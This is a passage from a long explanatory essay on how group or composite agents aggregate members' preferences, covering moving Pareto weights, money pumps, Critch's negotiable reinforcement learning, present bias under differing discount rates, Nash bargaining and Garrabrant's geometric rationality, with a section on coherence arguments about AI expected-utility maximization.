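A trader can do much better by selling to the members separately. Suppose that when Ann is rich, he sells her a standing invitation to join another group, which makes leaving worth 0.02 more to her. She doesn't plan to use it, but the composite must now offer her 0.153 instead of 0.133 to keep her, so she gains if the invitation costs less than 0.02. Bob can't deter her by threatening to stop sharing, because the invitation protects her if he does. The next time Bob is rich, he has the same reason to buy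 one.

These figures, like those for the tickets, are new calculations from Ann and Bob's example:

| Invitations | Value of the plan to the favoured member | Value of the plan to the other member | Average utility per date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | −0.189 | −0.007 |
| One for each member | 0.153 | −0.234 | −0.011 |

Each member gains 0.020 when favoured but loses 0.045 when the other is favoured. The trader can now charge them again to cancel both invitations. If Bob is the favoured member then, new terms could still give him 0.153 while raising the plan's value to Ann from −0.234 to −0.214, so she would pay almost 0.02 for the cancellation. Once the high income passes back to Ann, the two are back on their original terms but have together paid three fees. One of them may have gained at the other's expense along the way.

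Ann and Bob can only partly protect themselves by planning ahead. If they know that the trader will keep selling invitations, they can agree in advance to give the richer member a larger share, so neither has a reason to buy one. This saves the fees, but the larger share makes their insurance worse. The general argument doesn't rule out this loss, because the plan that would avoid it is no longer self-enforcing. With the trader around, a member who consumes only 1.12 when rich would buy an invitation.

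Their loss is also poor evidence that either of them is irrational. Gustafsson makes a related point about the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The dilemma arises only because they have different preferences, whereas a person in a money pump has the same preferences at every step and so should be able to coordinate with herself.

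### What the members would pay for commitment

A more honest trader could sell Ann and Bob a contract that a court would enforce. At date 1, with equal incomes, their self-enforcing plan is worth −0.018 to each, while full insurance would be worth 0. Each would give up to 0.018 units, or 1.8%, of that date's consumption for a binding contract. The trader can collect this payment only once, because Ann and Bob are then fully insured and have nothing more to buy. The sale isn't a money pump either, because they couldn't have had full insurance for free.

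Hertzberg (2026), in *Time-Consistent Individuals, Time-Inconsistent Households*, defines a price of this kind for couples who share their wealth. In his model, both partners discount the future at the same constant rate and agree on how quickly the household should spend. But each cares more about their own consumption than about the other's. Each therefore spends too much on themselves, because the spending reduces savings that the other would have shared. Both foresee the overspending, but neither can prevent it.

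Hertzberg measures the value of commitment as the largest share of initial wealth that the couple could give up for a binding plan without making either partner worse off. This share is higher when the partners are more self-interested.

Separate bank accounts do not always solve the problem. If one partner may later give the other money, or both may contribute to shared goods such as housing, a partner who saves more now could receive less help later. Only couples with completely isolated finances would save the right amount.

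Some laws provide this kind of commitment. Hertzberg points to a 1984 US law that requires both spouses to approve withdrawals from many retirement plans, and cites research showing that household saving rose after it was introduced.

### Does avoiding sure loss require a utility function?

Some writers on AI safety argue that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility. They say "coherence theorems" show that any agent that doesn't is liable to adopt dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

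The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects a set of axioms to a utility function but does not involve losses. Dutch-book theorems do concern sure losses, but they constrain a chooser's probabilities, not her preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, showing that an undominated policy maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

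Money-pump arguments could supply the missing step, but they need their own assumptions. Thornley focuses on one of these, completeness. Suppose a composite ranks one plan above another only when all its members agree. It then can't rank a plan that favours Ann against one that favours Bob, even if Ann's plan is made slightly worse. A trader might move the composite from Ann's plan to Bob's, and then to the slightly worse version of Ann's.

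Thornley's remedy is never to take an option worse than one already turned down. A chooser who knows the offers in advance, uses backward induction and has transitive strict preferences can follow this rule without ever acting against a preference.

Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump that would force a loss on anyone with incomplete preferences. It relies on the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, not on options already lost. Thornley's rule violates this principle, and Thornley sees no reason why a capable AI system would have to obey it.

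*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proves theorems about a version of the rule. The chooser considers the plans she finds acceptable now and discards any to which she strictly prefers a plan she found acceptable earlier. When outcomes are certain, she avoids dominated results whether she is naive or uses backward induction. When outcomes are uncertain, the result still holds for backward induction, but for naive choosers it requires that the probability of an event not depend on what they plan to do after it. The theorems assume that preferences are stable over time. Ann's and Bob's own preferences are stable, but a ranking based on their current weights isn't.

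Thornley's critics reply that every theorem has premises, and that people often leave some out when they describe it in words. Thornley agrees that a chooser who has complete and transitive preferences and avoids dominated strategies must be representable as an expected-utility maximizer. The disagreement is therefore partly about wording and partly about whether completeness is a reasonable assumption.

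Some critics argue that it is, because a trader can push a chooser with no preference in whichever direction loses her money. Thornley's rule blocks this. Others say that a chooser with one gap in her preferences hardly differs from an expected-utility maximizer, to which he answers that she could have any number of gaps. (John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that subagents would sign contracts that close the gaps, a proposal that needs separate treatment.)

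Ann and Bob's composite gives some support to both sides. Its current weights rank all plans, and it avoids foreseen losses whenever a better plan is self-enforcing. Yet it violates the independence axiom, and no single utility function predicts its choices from every menu. So avoiding sure losses does not guarantee that such a function exists.

The critics' argument is stronger, however, within one foreseen environment. The complete class theorem is closely related to the frontier result, with possible circumstances in place of members and probabilities in place of Pareto weights. A group that knows what it may face and can bind its members has good reason to use the same weights throughout. In the coin-toss example with menus A and B, equal weights would have raised each member's expected utility by 2. Before the toss, a trader could have charged each member almost 2 units of utility for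 a switch to equal weights, which the group could have made without paying anyone.

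## Do weights also move when every promise is binding?

Weights can move even if nobody can leave. The argument for fixed weights assumes that members share the same beliefs, discount the future at the same rate and can all see everything that matters. If any of these assumptions fails, the best contract usually changes the weights over time. Members who disagree about the facts will agree to give more influence to whoever turns out to be right, and an impatient member will trade later influence for more now. If members have private information, a member who gets more influence today may have to accept less later, and eventually one member may decide everything.

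### Betting on who is right

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studies two parties who build or buy a machine to act for both of them, such as two nations with one AI system or a couple with a household robot. The parties have different utility functions and beliefs, and each knows what the other believes. At the start, they agree on a policy that specifies what the machine will do after every possible series of observations.

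If Ann and Bob are the two parties, each judges a policy by their own beliefs. By the frontier result, an efficient policy maximizes

λ₁·E₁[U₁] + λ₂·E₂[U₂],

where E₁ is an expected value under Ann's beliefs and E₂ is one under Bob's. Each expected value is a sum over histories, in which every history counts in proportion to the probability that the member gives it. What the machine does after a history h therefore affects the total only through

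λ₁·P₁(h)·E₁[U₁ given h] + λ₂·P₂(h)·E₂[U₂ given h],

where Pᵢ(h) is the probability that member i gave at the start to the observations in h, taking the machine's own actions as given. The current weights are thus

M₁(h) = λ₁·P₁(h) and M₂(h) = λ₂·P₂(h).

After each observation, the composite multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member had assigned to the observation. Critch proves that a policy is efficient, meaning no other policy is better for both members, if and only if there are initial weights for which every choice maximizes the sum of the members' expected utilities under the updated weights.

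In Critch's example, Ann and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Ann is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If they agree to split it, each gets 20. If they agree that Ann gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

No fixed weights lead to this agreement. Giving one person the whole cake maximizes the weighted sum only if that person's weight is at least twice the other's, which can't be true of both Ann and Bob. Critch and Russell prove that any composite with fixed weights leaves at least one member expecting less than 27. Moving weights do lead to the agreement. If the weights start equal and the cake is red, Ann's is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so hers becomes nine times his, which is enough for her to get the whole cake.

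Suppose there is a second cake the next day. Its colour is independent of the first cake's, and each member has the same beliefs about it as they had about the first.

| Colours seen | Weight ratio (Ann/Bob) | Who gets the latest cake |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 9 | Ann |
| Green | 1/9 | Bob |
| Red, then red | 81 | Ann |
| One of each, in either order | 1 | They split it |
| Green, then green | 1/81 | Bob |

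Bob gets all of a green cake on the first day, but only half of a green cake that follows a red one, because each member has then been right once and the weights are equal again. Each member expects 27 from the first cake and 27.9 from the second. If the second cake's colour alone decided who got it, each would expect only 27 from it.

These bets need binding promises. Once the first cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing and would like to go back to equal weights. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts help only if the parties are still willing to honour them after the bets are settled.

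### What kind of utility function can include a bet?

If Ann and Bob agree about the probabilities, every observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio never changes. Critch recovers Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum as this special case.

When Ann and Bob disagree, we can still describe the composite as a single expected-utility maximizer. Desai and colleagues imagine a hidden coin toss at the start, with the initial weights as its probabilities. The result determines whether Ann or Bob is right about how the world works, and whose utility function is correct. The composite never sees the coin, but it learns about the result from its observations. The current weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are the probabilities the composite now assigns to the two results.

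In the cake example, we can even leave out the coin. Suppose the composite considers red and green equally likely, and its utility is 0.9·Ann + 0.1·Bob when the cake is red and 0.1·Ann + 0.9·Bob when it is green. It will then make exactly the choices that Ann and Bob agreed on. Its utility function is state-dependent, meaning the value of a division depends on the cake's colour, even though neither Ann nor Bob cares about colour.

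But no single belief about the colours, combined with a fixed sum of the original utilities, gives the same result. Under a shared belief, the probability of red multiplies both members' utilities from a red cake, and likewise for green. The probabilities therefore cannot change which division is best for either colour, so the composite would never give a red cake to Ann and a green one to Bob.

Critch admits that the hidden coin is a fiction that mixes up facts and values, because it treats evidence about the world as evidence about which utility function to pursue. He suggests that this confusion might resemble a common human experience. If a person's mind were a composite of this kind, a shift in its weights might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

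It is also doubtful that members should make such bets. The bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever the colour, while splitting the cake produces 40. Ann and Bob prefer the bet only because each expects to win. If both colours are in fact equally likely, the bet gives each of them an average of 15, compared with 20 from splitting. Pitis observes that such bargains are socially suboptimal if the agent acting for the members is better informed than they are, and recommends trying to bring their beliefs together.

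Critch's theorem assumes that the members have already taken each other's opinions into account and still disagree. If Ann knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, she should revise her beliefs before betting against him, and she might give up some weight in exchange for his information. Members may also gain by misreporting their beliefs, a problem Critch leaves to future work.

### Members who differ in patience

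Pitis's example of work and play showed that a composite whose members discount at different rates can put off work forever if it resets its weights every morning. Jackson and Yariv give a simpler example in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011), a working paper whose theorem appeared in a journal in 2015. Suppose Ann's discount factor is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.8, and they consume everything jointly. With equal weights, 10 units of utility today are worth 10 + 10 = 20 to the composite, and 15 units tomorrow are worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so it takes the 10 units today.

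If both rewards arrive a day later, the smaller one is worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the larger one 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so the composite plans to wait for the larger reward. But if it still weights its members equally the next day, it faces the original choice and takes the smaller reward.

Jackson and Yariv call this present bias. They prove that when members have the same tastes but differ in patience, any weighted sum of their utilities with fixed positive weights is present-biased. In a large group whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a reward t periods away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its immediate value in the sum of utilities. This is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists and economists often use to describe impulsive individuals.

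Jackson and Yariv's main theorem also covers collective utility functions that are not weighted sums. Suppose all the members have different discount factors. If a smooth collective utility function respects unanimity and is time-consistent, it must follow the preferences of a single member. Their definition of time consistency requires, among other things, that delaying two streams of consumption by a day never change which is better.

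The proof first shows that a collective utility function of this kind must have a constant discount factor. It then shows that if no member has that factor, some changes that every member wants would lower collective utility. In an extreme example, Ann cares only about today, Bob doesn't discount at all, and the collective function uses their average discount factor, 0.5. A change adds 1 unit today, takes away 6 tomorrow and adds 6 the day after. Ann and Bob each gain 1 unit, but collective utility changes by 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5.

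Voting doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a third member, Carol, joins the group with a discount factor of 0.5. Ann and Bob will outvote her to accept the change. Ann and Carol will then vote to replace it with an alternative with gains of 2, −6 and 3, which is worth 2 to Ann and −0.25 to Carol. But Bob and Carol prefer no change to this alternative, so they will vote to return to no change.

Jackson and Yariv also tested how people choose on behalf of groups with different discount factors. In a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, each of 60 subjects made 38 choices between two sets of payoffs for a group of three, and each choice determined what another participant earned. Nobody had to wait for the money, so the subjects' own impatience played no part. Tokens of three colours represented consumption at three dates. A member with a discount factor of 0.9 would get 1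 cent for a token of the first colour, 0.9 cents for the second and 0.81 cents for the third. The subjects saw only the resulting payoffs, but subjects who saw the tokens in additional sessions chose in much the same way.

In one pair of choices, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third received the same payoff whatever the subject chose.

| | Earlier reward (impatient, patient) | Later reward (impatient, patient) |
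|---|---|---|
| First choice | 105, 105 | 32, 144 |
| Both rewards one date later | 21, 95 | 6, 130 |

More than a third of the subjects took the earlier reward in the first choice and the later reward in the second, as someone who added up the payoffs would do. Over several such pairs of choices, Jackson and Yariv classified 75% of the 60 subjects as present-biased and one as time-consistent. Slightly under a third chose as if they were maximizing the total payoff, and the rest also cared about equality.

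### Weights that follow the calendar

In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2018) reply that a composite can take account of several members and still carry out its plans. They argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines two other properties, stationarity and time invariance.

Stationarity concerns choices made on a single day. It requires that if the composite prefers one reward to another, it also prefer the first when both arrive a day later. Time invariance requires the composite to rank possible futures the same way every day, with delays measured from that day. Time consistency in Millner and Heal's sense is dynamic consistency applied to the whole ranking of plans. Any two of these properties imply the third.

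A composite that respects members with different discount factors cannot be stationary, so it has to give up either time invariance or time consistency. Millner and Heal show that it can remain consistent if each member's weight shrinks at that member's own discount rate:

Mᵢ at date t = λᵢ·βᵢᵗ⁻¹.

In the example with rewards of 10 and 15, the weights on the second day are 0.5 for Ann and 0.8 for Bob. The smaller reward is then worth 13 and the larger one, which comes a day later, is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 15 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 15 = 13.35, so the composite waits, as planned.

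On this view, the laboratory results are evidence against stationarity, but they don't show that the subjects would have abandoned a plan, because each subject chose between complete streams and never had to reconsider later. Millner and Heal propose that a proper test should let a subject choose a stream for the group, pay out the first instalment, and then ask the subject to choose again from what remains.

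They also argue that changing the weights is often fairer. Their example is a pair of twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives them equal shares, and over the next ten years Ada spends most of hers while Bertha saves. A time-invariant planner who returns at that point sees two sisters with equal claims on the future and unequal wealth, so she gives some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would think this is unfair to Bertha.

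The time-consistent planner leaves Bertha's savings alone, and we can describe the planner's behaviour in two ways. If we count only the sisters' remaining lives, the planner gives Ada less and less weight. If we count everything since the inheritance, the planner weights the sisters equally throughout, and Ada's past enjoyment counts towards Ada's total. Both descriptions fit the same choices, so the changing weights need not mean that the planner's concern for either sister has changed.

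The argument is weaker when the group's membership changes. If each generation decides how much oil to extract from a national reserve, for example, Millner and Heal expect it to strike a new bargain over its own members' opinions. Time invariance is then a more realistic assumption, though that doesn't make the outcome fair to later generations.

Alcalá (2016), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, derives the changing weights from the efficient saving plan of a group that pools its capital, so they need not come from a planner's sense of fairness. At each date the plan multiplies every member's weight by that member's discount factor, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The composite's discount factor is the weighted average of the members' factors, so it rises as the more patient members gain weight.

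The weight of the most patient member approaches 1 over time. If Ann and Bob start with equal weights and discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, Ann's share of the weight falls to about 9% after five dates and 1% after ten. With logarithmic utility, her share of consumption equals her share of the weight. She agreed to this because she cares little about distant dates, but once those dates arrive she would leave if she could live on her own income.

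Pitis reaches a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns to maximize total reward. Normally the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action. Pitis proves that no composite with such rewards can satisfy the expected-utility axioms, dynamic consistency and shared indifference if every member counts and their discount rates may differ. One can usually find two policies that are equally good for Ann but not for Bob. The composite's ranking of mixtures of these policies then depends only on Bob, so it must discount as he does. By the same argument it must also discount as Ann does, which is impossible if their rates differ.

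The solution is to let rewards depend on history. In the work-and-play example, a day of play must be worth less to the composite once it has already played. The composite only has to track one extra number per member, recording how much discounting has changed that member's weight, rather than the whole past.

Pitis nevertheless doubts that a composite should follow its first plan forever, since this lets the first day's preferences decide everything. His compromise, which he calls historical discounting, updates the number yᵢ for each member by

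new yᵢ = η·yᵢ·(βᵢ/β) + (1 − η)·wᵢ,

where β is the composite's own discount factor, wᵢ is the weight that member i would get in a fresh start and η is between 0 and 1. With η = 1 the composite keeps to its original plan, and with η = 0 it starts again every day. Suppose the person in the work-and-play example gradually comes to value an occasional day off. With η = 0.98, she plays for a day, works for 50 days and then plays every tenth day. By the first day's standards this is worth 3.198, compared with 3.200 for the original plan. With η = 0 it would be worth only 2.635. The old weights fade slowly here, much like the promises that Brendon and Ellison recommend for governments.

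### Paying for influence with influence

Members can have the same beliefs and discount rates and still have private information. In *From Equals to Despots*, Carrasco and Fuchs study a group that must take one joint action at every date, such as a monetary union setting a common interest rate. At each date, every member privately learns which action, on a scale from 0 to 1, would suit them best, and members can't pay each other.

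If everyone reported honestly, the best rule would average the members' favourite actions with constant weights. But under this rule, members can gain by exaggerating. Suppose Ann's favourite is 0.7 and she expects Bob to report 0.5. An honest report would lead to an action of 0.6, so she reports 0.9 and gets 0.7.

Under the best contract, the composite gives a member who reports an extreme preference more influence over today's action but less over later ones. This discourages exaggeration, so Ann will ask for an extreme action only when it matters a lot to her. Carrasco and Fuchs compare this to a system in which members can save votes for the decisions they care about most, except that here members can also borrow votes from the future.

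At each date the composite maximizes a weighted sum of virtual utilities, which are the members' utilities adjusted for the temptation to lie. The weights move as the members trade influence. After a similar adjustment to the probabilities, the expected ratio of each member's weight to a reference member's at the next date equals the current ratio. This makes the ratio a martingale, and a martingale that can't become negative must approach a limit.

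But the weights can't settle while two members share influence, because the contract discourages extreme reports by changing members' later influence. They can settle only when one member has all the influence. Then nobody has a reason to lie, since the dictator gets their favourite action and the other members' reports no longer matter. Carrasco and Fuchs prove that even when the members start as equals, the best contract leads to a dictatorship in the long run with probability 1, much as two gamblers might play a fair game until one of them has all the chips.

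The members may still find the contract attractive at the start. If they are patient enough, it comes arbitrarily close to what they could achieve with honest reports. Small changes in later influence are then enough to discourage lying, and keeping the changes small presumably also delays the dictatorship.

Being able to leave would protect the weaker members. Carrasco and Fuchs note that when members can abandon a partnership, the threat of leaving limits how far one of them can dominate. So the freedom to leave, which forces the weights to move in Ann and Bob's income-sharing plan, can also stop them from moving too far.

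### Four causes compared

If members differ only in beliefs or patience, an observer who knows these and the initial weights can calculate every later weight without knowing what the composite can choose from. A single function therefore predicts the composite's choices from every menu, provided that the members don't renegotiate the initial weights for each one. If members can threaten to leave or have private information, the observer also has to know what they could gain by leaving or lying, which can change with the menu.

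| Cause | What the current weights depend on | Is the plan dynamically consistent? | What survives of "one utility function" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of leaving | Past temptations to leave | Yes, if the composite doesn't reset the weights | A fixed weighted sum at the start, among self-enforcing plans |
| Different beliefs | The probability each member gave to what the composite has observed | Yes, if the composite updates the weights after each observation | A fixed weighted sum at the start, with each member's own probabilities, and one state-dependent function for every menu |
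| Different discount rates | The date | Yes, if the weights follow the calendar | A fixed weighted sum at the start, and one function of dated outcomes for every menu |
| Private information | Past reports | Yes in Carrasco and Fuchs's model, if the composite updates the weights, but not in every contract with hidden information | A fixed weighted sum at the start, among plans that make honesty worthwhile |

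## How do moving weights relate to Nash bargaining and geometric rationality?

Ann and Bob started with equal weights because their situations were symmetric. Most groups need another way to set the weights, and the best known is the bargaining solution John Nash proposed in 1950. It gives each member a weight equal to one divided by that member's gain from the agreement. These weights change from menu to menu, even when nobody can leave and no time passes. Geometric rationality turns Nash's formula into a ranking of lotteries, and a composite that uses this ranking violates the independence axiom for the sake of fairness. Compared with a fresh bargain, this kind of fairness can lower a member's weight after bad news, whereas the threat of leaving raises it.

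### The weights in a Nash bargain

If two members fail to agree, they get their disagreement utilities, d₁ and d₂. The Nash solution is the attainable point with the highest product of gains,

(u₁ − d₁)·(u₂ − d₂),

among points at which neither member does worse than under disagreement.

Nash derived the formula from four conditions. The agreement must be efficient, it must not depend on the units of anyone's utility, and it must give equal gains when the members' positions are interchangeable. Under the last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, removing options the group would not have chosen leaves its choice unchanged. This condition differs from the independence axiom for lotteries. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) lists several models of offers and counteroffers that lead to the same agreement. In such models, the players want to avoid delay because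 they are impatient or because the talks may break down.

We can find the implied weights by looking at small moves away from the solution. Let x* and y* be the members' gains at the solution, and let x and y be their gains at any other attainable point. If the group can use lotteries, it can move a small part of the way from the first point towards the second. The logarithm of the product then changes at the rate

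(x − x*)/x* + (y − y*)/y*.

This rate cannot be positive, because the product is already at its maximum. So x/x* + y/y* is at most 2, which is its value at the solution. The Nash solution therefore maximizes a weighted sum of utilities in which member i's weight is 1/(uᵢ − dᵢ), with uᵢ taken at the solution.

We can use the same line to show why Nash's conditions allow no other answer. If we measure the first member's gain in units of x* and the second's in units of y*, the solution becomes (1, 1) and every attainable point lies on or below the line x + y = 2. If all points on or below that line were attainable, the members' positions would be interchangeable and they would have to choose (1, 1). Removing the unattainable points doesn't change the choice.

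On menu A, which offered 12 to Ann or 4 to Bob, the solution was (6, 2). The weights are 1/6 for Ann and 1/2 for Bob, so Bob's is three times Ann's, as in the earlier table. A member who gains little in utility units gets a large weight, and gain times weight is the same for both members.

Outside options can change the weights too. Suppose Ann and Bob divide 100 units of a good, and each person's utility is the square root of their share. If both would get nothing without an agreement, they receive 50 units each and have equal weights. If Bob would get a utility of 3.5 without an agreement, he receives 64 units and Ann receives 36. Bob's utility is 8, a gain of 4.5, and Ann's is 6, a gain of 6. Weights are inversely proportional to gains, so Bob's weight is a third higher than Ann's.

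Changing a member's disagreement utility changes the weights only if the frontier is curved. Menu A's frontier is a straight line. If Bob's disagreement utility rises from 0 to 1, the agreement moves from (6, 2) to (4.5, 2.5), but his weight remains three times Ann's because the slope is the same at both points.

### Two roles for an outside option

Bob's fallback of 3.5 improved his bargain even though he was already getting about 7.1. But in the income-sharing plan, the value of leaving matters only if a member would otherwise leave. To compare the two cases, we can suppose that Ann and Bob first meet when Ann has the high income. In the second row of the table, they use the Nash solution to choose among all self-enforcing plans, with living alone as the disagreement point. The figures in that row are newly calculated from the running example.

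| How they settle the terms | Weight ratio (Ann/Bob) | Ann's consumption | Value to Ann | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal initial weights, with Ann's raised just enough to keep her | 1.27 | 1.12 | 0.133 | −0.189 |
| Nash bargain | 1.89 | 1.31 | 0.36 | −0.54 |

Living alone would be worth 0.133 to Ann and −0.966 to Bob. With equal initial weights, Bob gets the whole benefit of the agreement, whereas in the Nash bargain they share it. So the moving weights of an efficient plan do not come from a series of Nash bargains. A couple who struck a new Nash bargain at every date would have no commitment, and their weights would respond to changes in outside options even when neither of them wanted to leave.

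Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, combine both roles in larger groups, where several members may leave together. Their solution subtracts each individual's disagreement utility but treats subgroups' threats as constraints, which matter only when they bind. They cite an earlier argument by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton that a threat to leave is credible only if leaving is better than staying for whoever makes it.

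Subgroups also create a problem for the weights. Ann and Bob will leave a larger group together only if both gain by it, so the others can keep them by satisfying either one. One agreement may satisfy Ann and another Bob, while the average of the two satisfies neither. The set of agreements that survive all threats to leave may therefore not be convex, and the agreement in it with the largest Nash product may not maximize any weighted sum of utilities.

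### Before or after the lottery

Menus A and B also show that the outcome of a Nash bargain depends on when it takes place. If Ann and Bob wait to bargain until the coin has selected a menu, each expects 4. If they bargain before the toss, they choose among whole policies, and the policy with the highest product gives them 6 each.

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proves that if an efficient rule gives the same result whether the group chooses before or after a lottery, it must be utilitarian, which here means that it maximizes a fixed weighted sum of members' utilities. His condition, linearity, requires that if the group may face either of two sets of options, the expected utilities it settles on in advance are the average of those it would settle on in each case.

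The frontier result implies that an efficient policy maximizes some weighted sum across both menus, so its choice from each menu must maximize that same sum. A rule that is efficient both before and after the lottery must therefore use the same weights on both menus.

Myerson's second theorem replaces linearity with the weaker condition that no member should expect to lose by settling early. Only two kinds of rule still satisfy this condition together with efficiency and independence of irrelevant alternatives. One maximizes a fixed weighted sum, and the other equalizes the members' gains in fixed units. Nash's solution is neither, so in some cases a member would rather wait.

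Some economists have therefore looked for a bargaining rule that handles lotteries better but doesn't depend on the units of utility. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian solution* (Baris, 2018) replaces Nash's independence condition with a weak form of linearity. The result is the relative utilitarian solution, which rescales each member's utility so that disagreement has utility 0 and their best attainable outcome has utility 1, then maximizes the sum.

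*Rational Bargaining* (Peitler 2024) derives the same solution from the requirement that a group should never gain by randomizing. Nash's solution fails this test. An arbitrator who follows it and must give one indivisible item to one of two people would toss a coin, but an expected-utility maximizer never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its results.

However, Peitler requires only that the group have some expected-utility ranking on each menu, and this ranking may differ between menus. The relative utilitarian weights move whenever someone's best attainable outcome changes, so this solution can still give different answers before and after a lottery.

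### Garrabrant's definition

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant turns the product into a ranking of all lotteries. Each member has a utility function with values between 0 and 1 and a weight λᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The composite prefers the lottery L with the higher value of

E_L[u₁]^λ₁ · E_L[u₂]^λ₂ · …,

where E_L[uᵢ] is member i's expected utility from L. This is a geometric mean of the members' expected utilities. With two equally weighted members, it is the square root of their product, so the best lottery is the Nash solution with disagreement at zero. Garrabrant interprets the weights as probabilities, as if the chooser did not know which member she would turn out to be.

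The formula takes an ordinary average over chance and a geometric average over members. If both were geometric, the composite would maximize the expected value of λ₁·ln u₁ + λ₂·ln u₂ + …. It would satisfy the independence axiom but could override a unanimous group. Suppose every member prefers an even chance of utility 0.9 or 0.25, which averages 0.575, to a certain 0.5. The composite would choose the certain 0.5, because the geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.25 is about 0.47.

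A geometrically rational composite thus has one ranking for every menu, as long as the members' disagreement utilities stay at zero. On a graph of the members' expected utilities, its indifference curves bend, whereas Harsanyi's are parallel straight lines. The slope of the curve at the chosen point gives the current weights, so they change with the menu even though the ranking doesn't.

A weakness of the formula is that any option giving a member nothing scores zero, however good it is for the others. Among such options, the composite is indifferent to improvements that harm nobody.

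### Alice and Bob choose a city

In Garrabrant's main example, a married couple, Alice and Bob (not the Bob who is Ann's neighbour), are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job in California. He would like that much more than either city, and Alice considers it about as good as Boston. Garrabrant puts the chance of the job at 80% but gives no utilities, so the utilities used here are illustrative.

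| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

If California is not a possibility, Boston scores 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and Atlanta scores 0. No lottery between the two does better than Boston for certain. (The scores here leave out the square root, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

If California is an option, the couple can plan to go there if Bob gets the job and to one of the other cities if he doesn't.

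| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| California, otherwise Boston | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.43 |

The couple now make Atlanta their second choice. They prefer Boston to Atlanta, but they prefer an 80% chance of California and a 20% chance of Atlanta to the same mixture with Boston in place of Atlanta, so they violate the independence axiom. Bob already expects so much from California that the couple give Alice her way if the job falls through.

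A weighted sum favours Boston over Atlanta only if Bob's weight is more than 5/3 times Alice's. When Boston and Atlanta are the only options, the implied ratio is exactly 5/3, so the sum leaves them tied and the product is needed to select Boston. When California is possible, Bob's implied weight falls to 0.60/0.80, or 3/4, of Alice's, so the sum favours Atlanta over Boston.

This is also a case in which a member would rather wait. If the couple postponed the decision until they knew about the job, they would choose Boston after bad news, and Bob would expect 0.86 instead of 0.80.

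The ranking under relative utilitarianism also reverses here. When the only options are the two cities, Boston beats Atlanta by 1.5 to 1. For the two plans, relative utilitarianism divides Alice's utility by 0.60 and Bob's by 0.86, and the plan with Atlanta as the second choice wins by 1.93 to 1.83. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* proposes avoiding this reversal by setting the utility scales once, using the best and worst of all the alternatives that could arise. If these are the three cities, the couple choose Atlanta over Boston whether or not California is possible. But their choice between two cities then depends on how they feel about a third that may not be available.

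### The trader's offer

A trader might try to construct a Dutch book, a set of trades that guarantees the couple a loss. He lets them choose their plan and waits until Bob hears that he didn't get the job. He knows that they would have chosen Boston over Atlanta if those had been the only options, so he offers to change their destination to Boston for a penny.

Garrabrant replies that the couple will turn the offer down. They still count the possible worlds in which Bob got the job, and Atlanta is part of a plan that treated both of them fairly across those worlds. He calls this being updateless, because they do not fully adjust their aims when they learn which world they are in. Their reasoning is much like that of Machina's mother, who refuses to toss the coin again.

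California already contributed 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to Alice's expected utility and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 to Bob's. If the remaining choice gives them utilities a and b, the whole plan scores (0.4 + 0.2a)·(0.8 + 0.2b). This ranks options in the same way as (a + 2)·(b + 4), so after the bad news they maximize (a + 2)·(b + 4). Atlanta scores 12 and Boston 10.75, so they have no reason to pay the trader.

Garrabrant goes further and imagines that Alice and Bob had never considered what to do without the job. They accept an offer, and then the employer's money disappears overnight. He thinks they might still choose Atlanta because they would have planned to do so if they had thought about it. This is harder to defend because they never agreed on such a plan, and the right choice depends on how likely the job would have seemed at some earlier time. If the chance had been 20%, the best plan would have been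 to toss a biased coin with only a 29% chance of selecting Atlanta.

### When Bob can leave after bad news

The couple's plan assumes that Bob keeps his promise to move to a city worth nothing to him. Suppose instead that, after bad news, he can leave Alice for something worth 0.2 to him. The disagreement point stays at zero to keep the comparison simple, so his option to leave acts only as a constraint.

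If the couple choose Atlanta with probability p and otherwise Boston, Bob's expected utility after the bad news is 0.3·(1 − p). He will stay only if this is at least 0.2, so p can be at most 1/3. Within this limit, the product is highest at p = 1/3, where Alice expects 0.533 and Bob 0.84. Bob must decide whether to stay before the couple draw lots, since he would leave if he knew that Atlanta had won.

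| Situation | Choice after bad news | Bob's weight relative to Alice's after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| California was never possible | Boston | 1.67 |
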